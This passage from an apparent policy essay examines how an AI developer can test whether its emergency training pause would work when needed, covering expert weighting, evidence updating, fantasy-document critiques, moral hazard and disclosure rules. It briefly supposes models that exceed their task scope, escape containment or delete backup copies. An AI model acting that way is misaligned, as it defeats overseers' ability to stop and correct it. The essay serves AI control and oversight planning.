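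The second method is better for this purpose. If the developer turns out to need a pause, that is some evidence that the expert who thought a pause would likely be needed understands the situation better, so this expert's view of whether a pause is feasible should count for more. The result shows a wrong-way risk that neither expert believes in, because the expert who is more worried about needing a pause is also more pessimistic about achieving one. A report should explain this, or readers may think the panel identified a cause of the risk.

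### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who perform well on questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low estimate with a 5% chance of being too high, a median estimate, and a high estimate with a 5% chance of being too low. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect one true value below the low estimate, nine between the low and median estimates, nine between the median and high estimates, and one above the high estimate.

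The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from the expected pattern at least as far as this expert did. If eight of the 20 true values fall outside an expert's range, four on each side, and the rest split evenly around the middle figure, the score is about 0.006. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by being vague. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

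The method scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of 45 early studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the method's own measure of success and the same questions that had determined the weights. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) avoided reusing questions in 49 later studies by setting the weights with about 80% of them and testing on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of these studies, though still on the method's own measure. The advantage came from narrower ranges, while calibration was slightly worse.

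Cooke and colleagues also randomly swapped answers between the members of each panel to test whether the differences between experts could be due to luck. Experts in the real panels differed far more than those in the shuffled ones, which suggests that some experts are more skilled than others.

The small number of questions is a weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's view that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated. Questions with a common influence also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. For example, an unexpected recession could make a good forecaster wrong about growth in ten countries at once, and the standard score would count this as ten separate mistakes. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in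 Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones.

Hardly any questions with known answers are suitable for calibrating experts on an unprecedented AI emergency. The Brexit study had a similar problem because it asked about food prices after an event with no close precedent. Its facilitator used past changes in food prices as calibration questions. An AI developer could use unpublished drill times, the time taken to repair earlier models, and the share of customers who successfully moved to an older model. These are relevant, but they come from a single company in mostly quiet periods, so Calleo's criticism still applies. Experts who predict ordinary repairs well may also know little about repairs after a serious failure.

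Skill at estimating single quantities may not carry over to judging dependence either. Werner and colleagues describe a rainfall study in which the experts with the best calibration scores for single quantities were not the best at judging dependence. A developer should therefore probably start with equal weights, then check whether Cooke's weights would change the conclusion.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the experts' estimates are combined. In one study described by Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. If one engineer expects a repair to take 10 to 20 days and another expects 80 to 90, averaging their figures gives 45 to 55 days, which neither believes. The developer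 should keep both possibilities in the combined distribution.

### Updating the inputs with evidence

Each piece of evidence should change only the inputs it bears on. A drill in a quiet week is evidence about the wide-lead world, while a drill with the normal tools unavailable and customers at peak load is closer to conditions in the neck-and-neck world. Forecasts about rivals change the probabilities of the worlds. If the probability of the neck-and-neck world rose from 0.2 to 0.3 and that of the wide-lead world fell to 0.4, conditional feasibility would fall from 0.39 to 0.34. Executives' decisions in an exercise should inform the separate estimate of how often they would order a pause.

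Experts can say how much evidence their current view is worth, which determines how far a drill should move an estimate. If they hold each feasibility estimate as firmly as if they had seen ten attempts, the estimate of 0.9 for a wide lead counts as nine successes in ten. After 20 successful drills in quiet weeks, it becomes 29 in 30, or 0.97, and conditional feasibility rises only from 0.39 to 0.40. The estimate of 0.2 for the neck-and-neck world counts as two successes in ten. If three of four drills under those conditions succeed, it becomes 5 in 14, or 0.36, and conditional feasibility rises to 0.47.

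These figures are based on the assumption that if a drill succeeds, a real pause would have worked. A drill tests only whether engineers can stop the model, so the real change should be smaller.

The same evidence can easily enter the calculation twice. An engineer may raise her estimate after seeing a good drill, and an analyst may then raise the panel's average because of the same drill. Suppose the drill's result was three times as likely if the pause would work as if it wouldn't. Counting it once raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.43, but counting it twice raises it to 0.69. The organisers can either ask experts for estimates before showing them the drill and then update those estimates, or show them the drill first and use their estimates unchanged. They should record what each expert had seen before answering and which input each result changed.

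Experts who rely on the same sources also cause double counting. If ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as informative as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent experts, and adding more such experts could never raise that number above two. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly when sources are dependent.

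Dependence between experts may be a smaller problem in practice. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, found less of it than might be expected, though they note that more sensitive measures might reveal more. AI experts could be an exception, because almost everything known publicly about emergency pauses comes from the same few incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer could ask each expert to list the two or three facts that most influenced their answer. If eight of ten name OpenAI's September pause, consulting more outside experts who have read about it will add little information.

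### When experts disagree about the direction

Some experts may expect an emergency to make pausing harder, while others expect it to make pausing easier. Suppose average feasibility is 0.64, half the panel puts conditional feasibility at 0.32, and the other half puts it at 0.74. If the two halves agree about the chance of need, their combined estimate is 0.53, which looks like mild wrong-way risk even though no one on the panel expects that. The developer should report each group's estimate separately, with its reasons and the number of experts who gave it.

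The developer should also check whether the experts are imagining the same failure. They might all agree that a pause would work 80% of the time after a public breach and 20% of the time after hidden overreach. Those who think 20% of emergencies would be public would then put the pause's overall chance of working at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while those who think 90% would be public would put it at 0.74. They disagree only about how often emergencies would be public, so the developer can look for evidence on how many past incidents became public before a company had to act, though that record will leave out failures that stayed hidden.

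If the experts still disagree within each kind of failure, the developer should keep the range of their estimates. It can also use statements from experts who won't give a number. Druzdzel (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, proposes treating any statement an expert is willing to make as a limit on the possible joint distributions. Suppose the probability of need is 0.2 and average feasibility is 0.7. If an expert says only that a pause is less likely to work when there is need, conditional feasibility must be below 0.7. If she adds that it is less than half as likely to work as when there is no need, conditional feasibility must be below 0.39. A developer that required at least 0.5 would then know that the pause falls short if she is right.

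## Deciding what to change when a fallback fails the test

Suppose the developer requires at least a 50% chance that its pause would work when needed. Its experts' estimates for three worlds (a wide lead, a close race and a neck-and-neck race) imply only 39%, so the pause fails. The developer's next step should depend on why the pause failed the test.

| Result of the test | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
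| The pause works if it starts promptly, but detection or approval takes too long | Activate it earlier | Order a pause when the model exceeds its scope in 1% of tasks instead of 2% |
| One missing condition causes most of the failures, and the developer can arrange it now | Prepare that condition | Move customers' software to the previous model once a year as a trial |
| The main cause of failure is outside the developer's control | Add a fallback that doesn't depend on it | Cut the model off from outside systems while training continues |
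| The failure would be too fast for any available fallback | Strengthen the primary plan | Test for longer before giving the model new access |
| The pause rarely works in the most common failures, and every repair costs too much | Stop counting on it | Leave the pause out of the argument that the next training run is safe |

### Activating the pause earlier

An earlier trigger gives the pause more time to work, but it also causes more false alarms. The experts estimate how much an earlier trigger would help in each world.

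| World | Probability | Need | Feasibility now | Feasibility with the earlier trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide lead | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Close race | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Neck and neck | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Conditional feasibility with the earlier trigger is

(0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.235 = 0.57

The pause would now pass the test. In 1,000 futures, the developer needs a pause in 235, and the change raises the number in which it works from about 92 to 135, a gain of 43. If false alarms also rise from 5% to 15% of the 765 futures that don't need a pause, the change adds about 77 unnecessary pauses. It is then worthwhile only if one more success is worth more than about 1.8 false alarms. If each false alarm delays training by two weeks, containing one more failing model has to be worth about three and a half weeks of delay. Most people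 would accept that delay to contain an escaped model, but perhaps not to stop one that occasionally edits the wrong file.

This calculation assumes that the trigger fires whenever the fallback is needed, both before and after the change, and that executives always act on it. If both versions of the trigger miss a fifth of the cases where the fallback is needed, the break-even point rises to 2.2 false alarms. If the extra false alarms lead executives to act on about a third fewer alarms than before, the earlier trigger produces no extra successes.

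False alarms are hard to avoid because early evidence is usually poor. Capano and Toth (2024), in *Controversial issues in crisis management*, review research showing that someone in an organisation has often noticed signs of a coming disaster. But those signs tend to be weak, contradictory and scattered among units that don't share information. Capano and Toth find no fully convincing method for picking out the important signs. Some researchers recommend relying on experienced staff's intuition, which would be hard to write into a trigger. The developer should therefore look first for delays after the alarm, because removing an unnecessary approval also starts the pause sooner and causes no new false alarms.

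### Preparing conditions and adding a second fallback

Some conditions are much easier to arrange before an emergency. For example, a cloud company can agree beforehand whose order to obey, but during a breach its lawyers may want several days to check. Staff also need preparation. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses". Staff who know in advance that a pause could delay their work are probably less likely to resist one.

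Preparation helps only if what the developer prepared survives the primary plan's failure. A copy of the previous model is no use if the new model can delete it. Preparations also go out of date as customers change their software and engineers leave, so the developer has to repeat the test.

If the main obstacle is a close rival, the developer can't remove it by preparing more. A second fallback might avoid the problem. Suppose the developer could cut the model off from outside systems without stopping training, and this would contain the model 30% of the time in every world, independently of whether the pause works there. The chance that at least one fallback works would be 0.93, 0.65 and 0.44 in the three worlds. Weighted by need, the average is 0.57, the same as with the earlier trigger but without the extra false alarms. If the second fallback worked only when the pause did, it would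 not improve on the pause alone.

### Strengthening the primary plan

The chance that the developer needs a pause and the pause fails is 0.235 − 0.0915, or about 14%. The earlier trigger reduces it to 10%. A stronger primary plan that made the developer 30% less likely to need a pause in every world would also reduce it to 10%, but the pause would still fail its test because conditional feasibility would stay at 0.39.

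A better primary plan can make the fallback look worse. If the developer prevented every failure in the wide-lead world, it would be slightly safer, but conditional feasibility would fall from 0.39 to 0.33 because the remaining emergencies would all occur in closer races. The developer should therefore report conditional feasibility together with the chance that both plans fail.

### Ceasing to count on the fallback

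A developer can keep a pause plan that fails the test, because it may still work in some emergencies. But the developer has to remove the pause from any argument that a release or training run is safe, then check whether the argument still holds.

Anthropic did something similar when it made its commitment to pause depend on competitors. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes this as moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic did not cite a failed test, but anyone who was relying on a unilateral pause to protect against a dangerous model now has to find other protection or accept more risk.

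### Clarke's fantasy documents

Organisations often keep plans they have little reason to rely on. *Mission Improbable* (1999), by the sociologist Lee Clarke, calls these "fantasy documents". In them, organisations promise to control disasters that nobody knows how to control, and the plans serve mainly to convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

One of Clarke's cases is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which covered who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, recounts that in the early 1980s members of a congressional committee asked which survivors would write letters or pay bills, and who would be left to read them.

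Another case is the evacuation of Long Island after a nuclear accident. Moving hundreds of thousands of people would take a long time even if they all cooperated, and emergency workers might leave their posts to look after their families. This is wrong-way risk, because the accident that makes the evacuation necessary could also take away the people who would run it. Electricity companies based their nuclear accident plans on methods that had worked for natural disasters such as storms, much as an AI developer might rely on its record of pausing in quiet months.

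Guillén stresses that, in Clarke's account, these plans come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, consultants and protest groups, not simply from powerful people trying to deceive the public. A pause policy could become a fantasy document in the same way, without anyone lying. A regulator might ask for a plan, investors might ask for reassurance, and the safety team might settle for a paragraph that everyone can sign.

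Clarke's critics reply that planning can be useful even when the plan isn't. Armour (2014), in *Busting myths and building resilience*, argues that a plan's value comes from the work people put into it, and cites Eisenhower's preparations for the Normandy landings as evidence. Managing Research Library's *plan* summarises Cohen and March's older argument that plans are "excuses for interaction" because they start conversations between people who might not otherwise talk. Engineers and lawyers who meet to write a pause policy may learn whom to call, even if the policy is unrealistic.

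Eriksson and McConnell (2011), in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, argue that the quality of a plan doesn't alone determine the quality of the response, because many other things influence a crisis. According to Guillén, Clarke describes several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm, so he doesn't claim that planning is useless.

The reply is a good reason to keep planning, but not to rely on the resulting document. A developer that believes its planning has built useful skills can test them by giving the planners an emergency that their plan doesn't cover. It can also write the plan on the assumption that the organisation will be in trouble when the plan is used. Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, suggest plans that still give guidance after part or all of the organisation has failed. For the pause, this might mean telling the cloud company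 what to do if nobody at the developer answers.

### How a test becomes a formality

A test can also merely reassure people if the organisers choose scenarios that the plan will pass. For example, weighting the three worlds by how common they are across all futures would raise the pause's result from 39% to 64%. One warning sign is that half the test takes place with a wide lead, which is rare in emergencies. Another is that none of the scenarios comes from the team's own pre-mortem.

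Executives may also set the pass mark after seeing the results. A reviewer can detect this by asking for a dated copy of the mark and a record of every change. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening its published safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve" them. A pass mark needs a firmer rule, such as requiring an outside evaluator's consent to any change.

Findings can lead to no changes, as happened after the Crimson Contagion exercise. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that reports on the lessons of a disaster are often fantasy documents themselves, which organisations write to prove that someone in authority has "done something". If the same weakness appears in two successive reports, probably nobody was responsible for fixing it.

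A plan that an organisation keeps purely for reassurance is harder to recognise because it may look thorough, just as a bank's living will can look thorough even when its assumptions are unrealistic. A reviewer could ask the people named in the plan to describe their part from memory, and ask executives which decision they would change if the plan failed its next test. If the executives can't name one, the test has no practical purpose.

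### When a trusted fallback encourages risk

A developer that trusts its plan to pause may take less care to avoid needing it. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks because someone else will pay for the damage. Guillén reports Clarke's argument that people may do less to prevent failure when they believe there is an effective plan for dealing with it. He also finds Clarke inconsistent about whether fantasy documents increase danger or have no effect on daily work. Guillén suspects they do increase danger, but thinks Clarke's book should have supported this better.

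The three-world estimates show how much misplaced trust in a fallback could increase risk. Suppose a developer accepts a 10% chance that both plans fail. If it believes the pause works in 64% of emergencies, it can accept up to a 28% chance of needing the pause. If the pause actually works in 39% of emergencies, the chance that both plans fail is 17%.

More risk-taking can also cancel out an improvement to the fallback. The earlier trigger reduces the chance that both plans fail from 14% to 10%. But if staff respond by shortening their safety tests, and this makes them 43% more likely to need the fallback in every world, the chance returns to 14%.

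The developer can limit this effect by requiring the primary plan to meet its own standard as if there were no fallback. This may be too cautious when the fallback is reliable, but few AI fallbacks have enough evidence behind them to justify relaxing other safeguards.

### Who should see the weaknesses

Publishing a failed test can help people who want to defeat the fallback. A thief might learn that nobody can order a shutdown between midnight and 6 a.m. If inspectors enforcing an international halt admitted that they usually miss computing clusters below a certain size, a government that wanted to cheat would know to build smaller ones, and fear of detection would no longer deter it.

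Secrecy also keeps customers from preparing for a withdrawal that is likely to go badly, and it lets executives hide a weakness indefinitely. A developer can avoid much of this by showing the full results to an independent reviewer. The reviewer can publish whether the fallback passed and whether the developer's reasons for secrecy are sound, without describing the weakness.

Anthropic already has a procedure that could be used for this. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can remove details from its public reports on catastrophic risk if those details could help someone cause harm. External reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the omissions are reasonable. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation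 shouldn't depend entirely on business from Anthropic and similar companies.

However, this review is mandatory only when a report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body, has also been able to request a review since April 2026. The reports must discuss how effective Anthropic's safeguards are, but the policy doesn't specifically require fallback tests.

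Anthropic may also divide a report among several reviewers according to their expertise. One reviewer might judge how likely the model is to misbehave and another how well the fallback shutdown works, and neither would notice that the shutdown depends on the model. At least one person should review both.

### What policies and laws require

Anthropic once promised to rehearse a pause in training. Version 2.2 of its policy listed "pausing training in response to reaching Capability Thresholds" among several "incident scenarios" and said, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." This was close to a commitment to test a fallback in the conditions that would trigger it, but it set no pass mark and didn't mention rivals or customers.

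Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, contains no such promise. Anthropic may still run exercises under other policies. Its separate plan for complying with California's AI safety law describes how it would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

That law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. In Anthropic's summary, developers must be "accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". None of this requires them to test a fallback. But if a developer promised in its framework to drill its pause every year and didn't, it could apparently face a penalty. The threat of a penalty would make the promise more credible,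 but might also discourage developers from making it. Anthropic supports the law partly because it preserves "flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures".

METR (2025) published a template for frameworks meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. For models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, one suggested measure is to "establish incident response protocols with direct coordination channels to relevant national cybersecurity authorities". A developer could establish such a protocol without ever trying it. METR points out that the code doesn't prescribe the template's specific safeguards.

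Britain places a more direct requirement on emergency services. As *The myth of preparedness* notes, the Civil Contingencies Act "requires emergency responders to hold regular exercises". A similar rule for AI developers would have to specify the conditions of the exercise, or they could satisfy it with a drill in a quiet week. Someone would also have to judge the result. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that remit could confirm that a drill took place without checking whether the pause worked.

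### Questions for a reviewer

- Which release or training run would the developer delay if the fallback failed this test?
- Who chose the scenarios, and how common are they among the ways the primary plan could fail?
- When did the developer set the pass mark, and who has changed it since?
- Which people, software and suppliers do the primary plan and the fallback share?
- When did staff last carry out the fallback without those shared resources, and how long did it take from the first sign of trouble?
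- What evidence suggests that executives would order it with a rival close behind?
- Who is responsible for each repair, and has anyone repeated the test since?
- Would the developer still consider its next model safe enough to train if the fallback never worked?
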